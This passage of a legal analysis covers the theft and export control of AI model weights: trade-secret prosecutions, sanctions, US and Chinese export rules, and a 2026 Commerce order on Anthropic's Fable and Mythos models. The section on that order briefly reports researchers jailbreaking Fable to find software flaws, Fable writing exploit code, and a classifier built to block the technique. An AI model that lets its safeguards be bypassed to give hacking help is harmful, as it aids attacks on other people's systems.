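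Google did notice some new uploads that month. Ding told an investigator that he had uploaded the files only to keep a record of his work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Six days later he booked a one-way flight to Beijing. On 29 December, Google learned that he had presented himself as Zhisuan's chief executive at an investor conference. It then searched his network history and found the earlier uploads, which had begun more than 19 months before. The FBI searched his home on 6 January, the day before his flight.

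Google had the kinds of controls that courts tend to view favorably. It restricted the files to staff who needed them, required two-factor logins and logged transfers. The logs did not stop Ding, but they were very useful once someone had a reason to check them. He pasted material into a notes application, which would be much less practical for terabytes of weights. An insider with direct access to the weight files would have to remove them another way, and the case offers little evidence of whether Google would have caught that.

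In January 2026, a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria overturned the espionage convictions on 20 August and let the others stand. He had ruled earlier in the case that § 1831 does not require a foreign government to sponsor or coordinate the theft, Courthouse News Service reported. But prosecutors still had to prove that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government.

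Prosecutors had good evidence of Ding's later plans. He had applied to a Chinese government talent programme, and an internal Zhisuan memo discussed selling to state agencies. Nearly all of this evidence dated from autumn 2023, after the uploads had ended. According to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), Chhabria thought it suggested only that Ding had by then formed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government". Prosecutors pointed out that Ding had also downloaded the documents to his own computer in December 2023. Chhabria replied at a hearing that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

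The ruling matters for weights because an insider might copy a model first and look for a buyer later. If the buyer was a foreign government, the copying might be only ordinary theft. Sending the files to that government could still be economic espionage, because § 1831 also covers transmitting a secret, but prosecutors would have to charge and prove that act separately.

On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison. Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026) also lists two years of supervised release, more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, but Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026) gives the fine as $2,500. The Justice Department is appealing the espionage ruling, and Ding is appealing his conviction. The sentence is mild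 for secrets of this importance and, if it stands, may do little to deter an engineer who could sell a model for millions.

### When an employee moves to a rival

Elon Musk's company xAI has sued both a departing engineer and his prospective employer. In August 2025 it accused Xuechen Li of copying confidential files before leaving for OpenAI, and it soon won a temporary restraining order against him. In September it sued OpenAI, alleging that OpenAI had poached xAI employees and encouraged them to take secrets, including source code.

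Judge Rita Lin dismissed xAI's suit against OpenAI in February 2026. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi’s claims of trade secret theft* reported that the allegations might point to theft by former xAI employees, but not by OpenAI. Lin also refused to hold OpenAI responsible simply because it employed them. Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* explained that they did not work at OpenAI when the alleged thefts took place, and that xAI had no evidence they used the secrets after they arrived.

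xAI rewrote its complaint and lost again on 15 June. Lin held that asking a new recruit to talk about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026). This time she did not allow another attempt. The decision did not settle whether Li himself had done anything wrong.

Even if Lin had let the case go forward, xAI would have had to show what OpenAI did with the secrets. Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation* describes this as perhaps the harder problem, because an outsider would struggle to tell whether a particular file or method shaped a frontier model. Stolen weights would be easier to recognise, but the developer would need enough evidence to get past a motion to dismiss before it could examine the rival's files. Until then, it would probably see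 only the rival model's answers.

### Foreign companies

American courts can also reach some foreign companies. In November 2026, a federal jury convicted Huawei of conspiring to steal trade secrets and evade American sanctions on Iran, according to *Chinese Tech giant Huawei convicted of stealing trade secrets* (Davis, 2026). Huawei and Hytera both did business in the United States and sent lawyers to defend them. Ding lived in California, and OpenAI is based there. The law has mostly worked against people and companies already within a court's reach.

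Prosecutors had much more trouble with Pangang, the first company owned by the Chinese government that they charged under the EEA. They accused it of buying DuPont's secret process for making a white pigment. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* describes years of argument over how to deliver a summons to a company with no American address, a problem that helped prompt a 2016 change in the federal rules.

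Pangang also claimed foreign sovereign immunity, which the Ninth Circuit rejected in 2021 and again in 2025. Under the EEA, a "foreign instrumentality" can be any entity that a foreign government substantially owns, controls or sponsors, while statutory immunity requires direct majority ownership. A company's government ties can therefore support an espionage charge without giving it that immunity. The trial began on 7 July 2026. Six days later, the Justice Department permanently dropped the case without explaining why. Walter Liew, the California engineer who sold Pangang the secrets, had received a 15-year sentence in 2014.

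### A foreign intelligence service

The Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act generally bars lawsuits in American courts against foreign states, including their intelligence services. Its exception for commercial activity may not help a developer. In 2020 the Ninth Circuit dismissed a suit by Elliott Broidy, an American businessman who accused Qatar of arranging to hack his computers and made claims that included trade secret theft. The court did not consider covert espionage a commercial activity. A developer could argue that stealing weights to help a national AI company is different, because the purpose is to compete in a market. That argument is uncertain, since the statute defines commercial activity by the nature of an act rather than its purpose.

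Prosecutors can charge individual foreign officers, but they need to catch them to put them on trial. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted five Chinese military officers for hacking American companies, and none has stood trial. In 2018 Belgian police arrested Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security who was after aircraft engine secrets, when he travelled to Belgium to meet a source. An American court sentenced him to 20 years, but he went home in a prisoner exchange in 2024. An officer who steals weights over the internet doesn't need to travel, which makes an arrest like Xu's less likely.

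The developer might instead sue a company that received the weights from the service. It would have to prove that the company had them and knew, or had reason to know, that they were stolen. This may be hard to prove, because intruders often route their attacks through machines in other countries, and American intelligence agencies may know who was responsible but refuse to reveal their sources in court. If the developer won, it would still have to find assets to collect from. If the company had none in the United States, a foreign court would have to enforce the judgment, and a court in the country that ordered the theft is unlikely to do so.

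### Sanctions

Foley & Lardner's *What Every Multinational Should Know About … The First Use of Economic Sanctions* says that lawsuits and prosecutions often fall short when thieves or their beneficiaries are overseas. The Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022, which became law in January 2023, provides another tool. It requires sanctions on foreign persons who knowingly engage in, or benefit from, significant theft of American trade secrets, if the theft poses a significant threat to national security, foreign policy or the economy. The executive branch decides who qualifies, so it can impose sanctions without a trial.

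The government first used the Act on 24 February 2026. The State Department's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates* (2026) announced sanctions on Operation Zero, a Russian dealer in hacking tools. The case involved eight tools that Peter Williams, an Australian employee of an American defence contractor, had stolen. The tools exploited unpatched software flaws. The sanctions also covered the dealer's owner and a related company in the United Arab Emirates, according to King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026).

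The second known use followed from the Ding case. On 19 October 2026, the State Department sanctioned Zhisuan, its investor MiraclePlus (a startup programme) and three entities linked to MiraclePlus. The Treasury notice in Mr. Sanctions' *October 19, 2026* (2026) blocks the property of a MiraclePlus fund, prohibits nearly all transactions with it and restricts loans from American banks. China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026) adds that Americans may not buy significant amounts of the entities' shares or bonds. China's commerce ministry objected and promised "necessary measures", according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026).

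These sanctions came two months after Chhabria found too little evidence that Ding meant to help the Chinese government. That finding did not prevent them, because the Act does not require a link to a government. The Act also allowed the State Department to punish an investor that no court had convicted. Investors elsewhere now have a reason to ask where a startup got its technology, which may deter some buyers of stolen weights.

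However, sanctions hurt most when the target needs American banks, investors or customers. An intelligence service that uses a stolen model for its own hacking needs none of these. The State Department also cannot sanction a thief it has not identified.

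## When sending model weights abroad needs a licence

Export controls apply when somebody sends technology abroad, and they mostly bind the technology's owner, whereas lawsuits, prosecutions and sanctions come after a theft. An American developer must check four things before putting its weights on a server in another country: what the files are, where they are going, who will receive them and what the recipient will do with them. As of December 2026, it can send most weights to most countries without a licence. A rule that BIS issued in January 2025 would have required a licence to send the weights of the most advanced closed models almost anywhere.

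### Which files and transfers the rules cover

The EAR apply to goods, software and technology that are "subject to the EAR", which means, with some exclusions, everything in the United States and everything of American origin, wherever it is. A model trained in Virginia is still subject to the EAR after its developer copies it to Dublin. Some foreign-made items are subject too, either because they contain enough controlled American content or because their makers used certain American technology or equipment. BIS calls items in the second group "foreign direct products".

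BIS lists the items it controls most closely on the Commerce Control List. Each entry has a code called an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN). In 4E091, the 4 stands for computers and the E for technology. An exporter finds the entry that describes its item, then checks whether the entry's reasons for control require a licence for the destination. An item that is subject to the EAR but fits no entry is called "EAR99" and usually needs no licence.

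Weights fit these categories awkwardly. The EAR define software as programs, and technology as information needed to develop, produce or use something. A weight file isn't clearly software, because it does nothing without a program to run it, or clearly technology, because people can learn little from reading it. In 2025 BIS classified the weights of the most advanced models as technology. The classification of other weights is less clear, which matters because some of the rules below are stricter for technology and source code than for compiled software.

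Under § 734.13, sending or taking an item out of the United States in any way is an export. Uploading weights to a server in Frankfurt is an export, and so is carrying them there on a drive. No sale is required, so a developer exports its weights even when it sends them to its own foreign subsidiary.

Under the EAR, releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign person within the United States also counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence. This "deemed export" needs a licence if sending the same technology or code to that country would. US citizens, US permanent residents and certain refugees do not count as foreign persons.

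Section 734.15 defines "release" as letting a foreign person inspect an item in a way that reveals the technology, or exchanging the technology with them in speech or writing. When BIS adopted the definition in 2016, it explained that theoretical access alone is not a release. There is therefore no release if a foreign engineer could have opened a weight file but never did. If weights count as technology, there probably is one when the engineer copies the unencrypted files to a laptop.

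### Published and encrypted weights

Under § 734.7, published technology and software are not subject to the EAR. Publishing means making them available to the public "without restrictions upon" further dissemination, for example by posting them on a website that anyone can visit. An ordinary open-weight release qualifies, so a developer can post its weights for anyone to download, including people in embargoed countries, even if sending the same files privately to one of those people would have needed a licence.

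Meta's LLaMA is a harder case, because Meta shared the weights only with approved researchers and somebody else put them online. The regulation does not require the owner to be the one who publishes, so on a literal reading the leak took LLaMA outside the EAR. BIS might well resist that reading, since it would let a thief remove a licence requirement by posting the files. Some open-weight model licences also limit how people may use the models. Those limits probably do not affect the exclusion, which depends on restrictions on passing the files along.

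BIS has narrowed the exclusion before. Files that a 3D printer can use directly to make a gun remain subject to the EAR even after someone posts them online, and so does some encryption software. Neither exception covers weights, but the gun exception would be an obvious template for a government that wanted to control open-weight releases.

Section 734.18 also excludes some encrypted transfers. Sending or storing unclassified technology or software is not an export if the files stay encrypted from the sender to the intended recipient, the encryption meets a federal standard or is at least as good, and no third party has the means to decrypt them. The sender also must not intentionally store the files in Russia or in a Group D:5 country. Group D:5 is BIS's list of countries under an American arms embargo, and it includes China.

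This lets a developer keep an encrypted backup in Ireland without exporting anything. It is much less useful for a model that has to run there, because the chips can't use the weights until they are decrypted. Once that happens in Ireland, the developer can probably no longer rely on the exclusion. Hardware that keeps data encrypted until it is inside the processor comes closer to qualifying, but BIS does not seem to have said whether decryption inside the processor would rule out the exclusion. Sharing the key is also restricted. Under § 734.19, knowingly giving someone a password or key that will release technology needs the same authorisation as giving them the technology.

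### What an unlisted model still needs

A developer still needs authorisation to send EAR99 weights to some countries and organisations. Nearly all American exports to Cuba, Iran or North Korea need it. Most foreign organisations on BIS's Entity List cannot receive even EAR99 items without a licence. BIS added Huawei to the list in 2019 and the AI developer Z.ai, then called Zhipu, in January 2025.

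Exports for some uses also need a licence, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and on missiles. An exporter needs one to send any item, listed or not, if it knows the item is for a military intelligence body in China. But the broader rule on the Chinese military has traditionally covered only specified items, which do not include EAR99 technology. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot protect itself by refusing to ask questions.

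BIS can also impose a licence requirement on one company by sending it an "is informed" letter, as it did to Anthropic in June 2026.

### What ECCN 4E091 would have controlled

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) created the entry for weights, along with a much larger set of rules on AI chips. BIS, like RAND, thought a model's architecture was fairly easy to find out, so it controlled the weights instead. It also thought that exporting weights to any country increased the risk of theft, even if the recipient was trustworthy and the country was an ally.

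The entry covered closed weights from models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations. BIS left out open weights, as it generally does with published technology. It also left out closed models weaker than the best open one, since a foreign government has little reason to steal a model when it can download a better one. This second exclusion is sensible but could have been hard to apply, because one model may be worse than another at conversation but better at finding software flaws, and an exporter would need to know which ability counted. The exclusion would also have covered more closed models whenever a better open model came out.

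For everything the entry did cover, BIS required a licence worldwide. The main way around it was an exception for companies based in the United States or any of 18 other places:

- Australia, Canada, Japan, New Zealand, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom
- Belgium, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain and Sweden

Under the operative text, which AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces, eligibility for the exception depended on where the recipient and its ultimate parent company had their headquarters. At the same data centre in Brazil, a German company could receive weights without a licence, but a Brazilian company needed one. No recipient in Macau or a D:5 country could use the exception.

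The exception also required the recipient to store the weights in a facility that met three paragraphs of BIS's guidelines for approved data centres. This was the closest the EAR came to a security standard for weights, but it applied only to weights exported under the exception, so a developer that kept its weights in the United States did not have to meet it. The deadline for meeting the three paragraphs was 15 January 2026, compared with 15 May 2025 for the rest of the rule.

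Two other provisions extended the entry beyond American developers. One was a foreign direct product rule, under which the weights of a model trained abroad were subject to the EAR as though they were American if the training facility was equipped with controlled AI chips. Most serious training runs outside China would have met that test because they use controlled chips. According to AGORA's text, a foreign-made model stayed within the rule after further training, fine-tuning or quantisation, so a company could not avoid the rule by slightly altering the files.

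Cloud companies also received a warning. When a customer based outside the 19 favoured places rented computing power to train a covered model, the provider was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. If the customer then exported them without a licence, the provider might have been liable for helping.

### Three invented models

As a rough rule, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter (weight) the model uses, for each token of its training text. This estimate is accurate enough to show how the entry would have worked.

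Larch is a closed American model, better than any open one. It has 800 billion parameters, and its developer trained it on 40 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10^11) × (4 × 10^13) ≈ 1.9 × 10^26

Larch is subject to the EAR because a developer in the United States made it. 4E091 would have covered it because it is unpublished, its training compute is nearly twice the threshold, and no open model is better. The developer could have sent it to a German company's secure data centre under the exception, but would have needed a licence to send it to an Indian company. If someone had later released a better open model, 4E091 would no longer have covered Larch, and the developer could have sent it to India without a licence, as long as no other restriction applied. Today Larch is probably EAR99, and neither transfer needs a licence unless restrictions apply to the recipient or the use.

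A company in Singapore trained Cedar there on controlled American chips. The model has 500 billion parameters and was trained on 45 trillion tokens, which took about 1.35 × 10^26 operations. It is closed and ahead of the open models. Although no American developed it and it has never been in the United States, the foreign direct product rule would have made it subject to the EAR under 4E091 because of the chips. Sending it from Singapore to a customer in India would have required a US licence, and the customer's own quantised copy would have remained controlled too. Without 4E091, the foreign direct product rule for weights has nothing to apply to, so Cedar is now probably outside the EAR.

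Aspen is American and closed, and at 2.4 trillion parameters it is the largest of the three. But it is a "mixture of experts" model, which uses only 40 billion of those parameters for each token. Training it on 30 trillion tokens therefore takes 7.2 × 10^24 operations, about a fourteenth of the threshold. 4E091 would never have covered it, however capable it was. Counting operations has this weakness in general, because a developer that learned to train more efficiently would have faced less regulation for an equally capable model.

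### How the entry ended

BIS published the rule on 15 January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration, and gave companies until 15 May to comply. In May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision partly to protests from industry and allied governments. The entry stayed in the regulations for another year and a half.

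The Bureau of Industry and Security removed the AI Diffusion Rule on 19 November 2026. The bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the rule "has never been enforced". Morrison Foerster points out that some of the rule's chip provisions survive, but 4E091, its control on exporting model weights, does not.

A developer that exported covered weights without a licence between May 2025 and November 2026 broke a rule that was formally in force. BIS seems very unlikely to pursue such a case after publicly promising not to enforce the rule.

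The new rule focuses on computing power. It requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere if the exporter knows they will provide large amounts of computing to companies based in China or other D:5 countries. This may help a little against weight theft by limiting a thief's access to chips, but running a stolen model takes far fewer chips than training a rival to Larch.

### Is a licence for weights a restriction on speech?

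If the government revived 4E091, a developer might challenge it under the First Amendment, using an argument from the encryption disputes of the 1990s. The government had told Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, that he needed an export licence to post the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel sided with him in Bernstein v. US Department of Justice. The panel treated source code as speech because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. It treated the licence requirement as a prior restraint, a rule that makes people get the government's permission before they speak. Courts are very suspicious of such rules. The panel objected that officials had almost unlimited discretion and no firm deadline for a final decision, and that ordinary courts did not review their decisions.

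Bernstein is not binding precedent, because the full court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and the government then relaxed its encryption rules. But in Junger v. Daley (2000) the Sixth Circuit also held that the First Amendment protects source code. Some of the Bernstein panel's complaints still apply to export licensing. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most BIS decisions from the usual court review of federal agencies, although courts can still hear constitutional claims.

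Weights are harder to defend as speech than source code is. Other cryptographers could read the program Bernstein wrote, but nobody writes weights, and a researcher learns almost nothing from reading them. The Bernstein panel also expressly limited its ruling to source code, excluding compiled code, which weights resemble more closely because only machines read it. Even if weights count as speech, the government can restrict what code does more easily than what it expresses. In Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001), the Second Circuit agreed that DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs, was speech, but upheld an order against posting it because the order targeted what the program did.

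Supporters of the objection can answer that researchers do study weights, and publish them so that others can check and build on their work. That is a good argument for protecting open-weight releases, but 4E091 did not cover them. The developer would have been claiming a free speech right to send secret files privately to a commercial customer, and would probably have lost. A rule that required a licence to publish weights would be much more vulnerable to a free speech challenge. No court appears to have decided either question.

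### China's draft list

While the United States was removing its own export-control entry, China proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to its catalogue of controlled technology exports. China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology issued the proposal on 16 October 2026 as Announcement No. 48 (商务部, 2026). Stan (2026) reports that the proposed additions include model weights.

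The catalogue has two parts, as CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains. Nobody may export the technologies in one part, while those in the other are "restricted" and need approval. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, describes how the draft divides AI models. It would prohibit exporting a model trained on what China classes as "core data", and restrict a model trained on the less sensitive category of "important data". The core technology of any other large model would be restricted if it meets one of these tests:

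- its training took at least 10^26 operations
- it has at least 2 trillion parameters
- its abilities rank in the top ten worldwide

The operations test is the same as the American one, but the other two would cover models that 4E091 did not. Aspen would be restricted for its size alone if a Chinese company had made it. The ranking test deals with the problem of efficient training because it is based on what a model can do, but a developer can't know in advance whether a model will meet it. A model might enter the top ten when a rival withdraws its own, or drop out the week after release, and rankings differ between benchmarks.

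The draft does not cover technology that is already in the public domain through open-source release or academic papers. 荣 applies this to several Chinese models. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 would be restricted because it is closed and has more than 2 trillion parameters. Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max are also above 2 trillion, but their open versions would be exempt. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has only 1.6 trillion parameters and ranks in the top ten, which would be enough to restrict it if DeepSeek had not already published the weights.

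A developer that wants to publish a restricted model in future would need a licence but would get it automatically, the ministry's spokesperson said in 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), an interview carried by the state broadcaster. Installing a restricted model on a customer's machines abroad would count as an export. Installing it on the developer's own cloud abroad could also qualify for an automatic licence, because the ministry thinks the risk is easier to control there. This resembles BIS's idea of relaxing the rules for secure storage, although China's test depends on who runs the servers.

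Part of the announcement has been in force since 16 October and requires anyone exporting a technology on the draft list to register first. The duty covers selling the technology abroad, licensing it for use abroad, letting a foreign party become its owner or controller, and anything else the ministry specifies. Deals already under way on 16 October must be registered too. Exporters must decide for themselves whether their technology is on the list, and they report the sender, recipient, destination, purpose and expected price. 玉渊谭天's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事*, a post from an account affiliated with the state broadcaster, says that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered and gone ahead with open releases and foreign licensing.

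Meta's deal to buy Manus, an AI agent, probably influenced the rule about foreign control. A Chinese team developed Manus before moving its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed that December to buy it for more than $2 billion. In April 2026 the Chinese government ordered the parties to undo the deal, and in August Manus announced that it was independent again. Under the interim rule, a Chinese developer of a listed technology would have to register before such a sale, so the government would learn of it earlier.

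Comments on the draft closed on 15 November. The previous revision, which covered battery technology, took from January to July 2025, so adoption by early December would have been unusually fast. The registration duty applies until a final version takes effect.

None of this covers theft, because a hacker neither buys nor licenses the technology. Chinese officials have separately discussed making the theft or leak of Chinese companies' proprietary model technology an offence under the National Security Law of 2015, according to the risk analysis firm RANE (2026), which summarised a Reuters report from July.

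### The European Union and the United Kingdom

Neither the EU's 2021 dual-use regulation nor the British control list has an entry for the weights of general-purpose models. Both regimes treat electronic transfer as export, and both exclude technology in the public domain. They can still require a licence for an unlisted item if the exporter knows, or the authorities tell it, that the item is for weapons of mass destruction or for military use in a country under an arms embargo. The UK has applied its military-use rule to China since 2022. Neither regime has a general equivalent of the deemed export, so a French developer that shows its weights to an American engineer in Paris has not normally exported them. European developers may also need to check American law, since weights received from the United States remain subject to the EAR.

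### Does a developer break export law when someone steals its weights?

A developer whose model weights are stolen and taken abroad has almost certainly not made an unlicensed export if all it did was fail to stop the thief. An export needs someone to send, take or release the item, and in a theft that person is the thief. Section 734.15 of the US Export Administration Regulations covers this fairly directly, because it says that anyone who causes a release of technology or software to themselves, by using a password "or otherwise", needs the same authorisation as someone who exports it to them.

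But the thief might not break export law either. If Larch is EAR99 and can be sent to Brazil without a licence, a Brazilian hacker who copies it commits several crimes but doesn't violate the EAR. A hacker who is in Iran or works for a company on the Entity List would violate the EAR by copying it without a licence, as would a Chinese military intelligence unit. The military intelligence rule may not cover China's Ministry of State Security, because it is a civilian agency.

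Under 4E091, the thief would have broken export law in nearly every case, giving prosecutors another charge to bring. A wilful violation carries up to 20 years in prison and a fine of up to $1 million, compared with a maximum of 15 years in prison for economic espionage. "Wilful" means roughly that the person knew the conduct was illegal. Prosecutors don't have to show that the person meant to help a foreign government, which they failed to prove against Linwei Ding. Removing the entry therefore took away a charge that might have been useful against insiders who steal first and look for a buyer later.

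The government can impose civil penalties on an exporter that did not know it was breaking the rules, as the D.C. Circuit held in Iran Air v. Kugelman (1993). BIS can fine a violator up to about $375,000 per violation (the 2025 figure, which rises with inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a model worth $1 billion, the maximum fine could be $2 billion, although BIS would have to decide how to value a transaction in which nobody paid. BIS can also bar the violator from exporting.

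Under strict liability, BIS would not need to prove what a developer with poor security knew, but it would still have to show that the developer did something the EAR prohibit. Its best argument might be § 764.2, which makes it a violation to "permit" a prohibited act as well as to commit one. If a developer knew for months that an intruder was copying its weights to Iran and did nothing, BIS could say that it had permitted the export. Ordinary carelessness is not usually permission, just as a person who forgets to lock the door has not usually permitted a burglary. BIS does not appear to have penalised any company simply because a hacker stole from it.

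A developer whose weights are stolen may be liable for something it did before the theft. Suppose it sends weights to a contractor in a country for which they need a licence, without getting one, and a thief then copies them from the contractor. The developer broke the law when it sent the files, regardless of the theft. The same is true if it gave a foreign engineer access without a required licence and the engineer later stole the model. BIS may well learn of the violation through an investigation into the theft. A developer could also become liable for what it does after someone else exports its weights illegally. If it learns that a customer passed its weights to a company on the Entity List without a licence, and keeps supplying updates for that copy, it is knowingly dealing with an illegally exported item, which the EAR also prohibit.

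The developer's liability is slightly harder to judge when the thief is an employee. Companies are often responsible for what their employees do, but normally only when the act is part of the employee's job and done at least partly for the company's benefit. Selling the weights to a rival meets neither condition. If an engineer instead emails them to the developer's Shanghai office to finish work on time, that probably meets both, and the developer would be liable if the transfer needed a licence.

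The EAR impose no general duty to secure unlisted technology. They prohibit unlicensed transfers of listed technology but don't specify how its owner must protect it in the United States. BIS can attach security conditions to a licence, as it did to the licence exception for 4E091, and a developer that accepts such conditions and ignores them violates the EAR even if nobody steals the weights. A developer that needs no licence has no such conditions to meet, so it could keep Larch on an unencrypted drive in an unlocked office in Virginia without violating the EAR.

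## Whether using a hosted model counts as an export

Customers of a closed-weight model use it on a server and never receive its weights. Developers had good reason to think they could sell this service to foreigners without an export licence, because BIS had long advised that using software on someone else's server is not an export. In June 2026 the Commerce Department took the opposite position on two Anthropic models. Anthropic responded by switching both off worldwide.

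### The order of 12 June

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, especially for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity. Researchers at Amazon, an Anthropic investor, found a way around Fable's safeguards (a "jailbreak") that got it to identify software vulnerabilities.

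On 12 June, Anthropic received an "is informed" letter signed by the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. These letters take effect immediately, without public rulemaking. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that the Commerce Department has fairly regularly used them to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular customers in China. This letter was far broader and, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), required Anthropic to get a licence before any export or transfer of Fable or Mythos to any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone.

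On 26 June, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to restore access to Mythos for a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and for Anthropic's own foreign staff. Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026) put the list at around 100 organisations. Fable remained unavailable, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. He withdrew the licence requirement for both models on 30 June, and Fable became available again the next day.

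In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that Lutnick could reimpose the restrictions if the company broke those promises or if circumstances changed. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests and answers, to recognise the technique in the Amazon report. The classifier blocked that technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it blocked harmless coding requests more often too. Anthropic also promised government testers expanded early access to its most capable models.

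### Two accounts of the danger

David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave the government's side, which *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* summarised (Rozenshtein, 2026). Sacks said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had demonstrated the jailbreak, and that Anthropic refused when the administration asked it to fix the problem or withdraw the model. He said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent the two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

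Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking Fable to read some code and fix its flaws. The flaws Fable found were minor and already known. Anthropic later tested other models and reported that several weaker ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws.

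Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result. On 30 June it acknowledged that Fable had written code to exploit one of the flaws, which it had not mentioned on 12 June. But it reported that every model it tested could write the same code, including its own much smaller Haiku 4.5. If so, cutting foreigners off from Fable did not deny them this ability. The government could still argue that a bypass that works on minor flaws might work on serious ones, but it does not appear to have published an evaluation that would let outsiders judge.

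### Is the model controlled technology?

The order depended on the argument that Fable is controlled technology and that letting a foreign person use it releases that technology to them. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign person is an export, so by this argument Anthropic needed a licence for every foreign user.

The claim that Fable is controlled technology is fairly strong if "Fable" means the weights. They are American and unpublished, so they are subject to the EAR. They did not have to be on the control list, because § 744.22(b), one of the two provisions Lutnick cited, lets BIS require a licence for any item subject to the EAR. But Mayer Brown points out that the letter covered the models, rather than their weights or source code, and that the department had never before treated a model that way. The EAR define technology as information required to develop, produce or use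 something else, which Lutnick did not identify.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* suggests that Anthropic could have relied on the exclusion for published software. That argument seems weak, because only a small group could obtain a copy of Fable. It would be stronger if the government were right that giving people access to the model releases it, since Anthropic was offering access to the general public.

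Even if the weights are controlled, the provisions Lutnick cited may not support a worldwide licence requirement. Section 744.22(b) applies when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown thinks the models' reported hacking abilities gave that concern some factual basis. The requirement is much harder to justify for a paralegal in Toronto. The government could argue that she might pass Fable's answers to Chinese intelligence, but so might an American, and Americans did not need a licence.

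The other provision, 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), fits the worldwide scope better. It authorises interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security, and it expressly mentions informing a company that it needs a licence. But the statute sets out a process for identifying those technologies, which involves several departments and public notice. The department does not seem to have put Fable or Mythos through that process in the three days between their release and the letter.

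### Does using a model release it?

The weakest part of the government's argument is the claim that access releases the technology. Inspection counts as a release only if it reveals the technology. BIS said in 2016 that potential access is not a release, and that briefly seeing an item may not be a release either. As Harvard Law Review notes, someone who uses Fable never sees its weights, architecture or source code. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) similarly notes that users abroad gain access to the model's capabilities while the weights stay in the United States.

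The order had a much firmer basis for Anthropic's foreign engineers, because an engineer who copies or examines the weight files gets the technology itself. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could backfire by excluding some of the researchers needed to fix the jailbreak.

BIS's past advice on cloud computing also favours Anthropic. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) describes three advisory opinions:

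- In 2009, BIS advised that a company renting out computing power is not the exporter when a customer uses it to produce data and then exports the data.
- In 2011, it advised that such a company does not need deemed export licences for foreign IT staff who can access customers' controlled data.
- In 2014, it advised that there is no export of software when customers use a program in the cloud without downloading it.

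The 2014 opinion comes closest to describing a Fable user. In all three opinions, BIS answered questions about particular facts, so it could distinguish Fable's case or change its position. But the opinions were still on its website in June, and companies had built businesses in reliance on them. Reversing them in a private letter to one company would be hard to defend as an ordinary reading of the rules.

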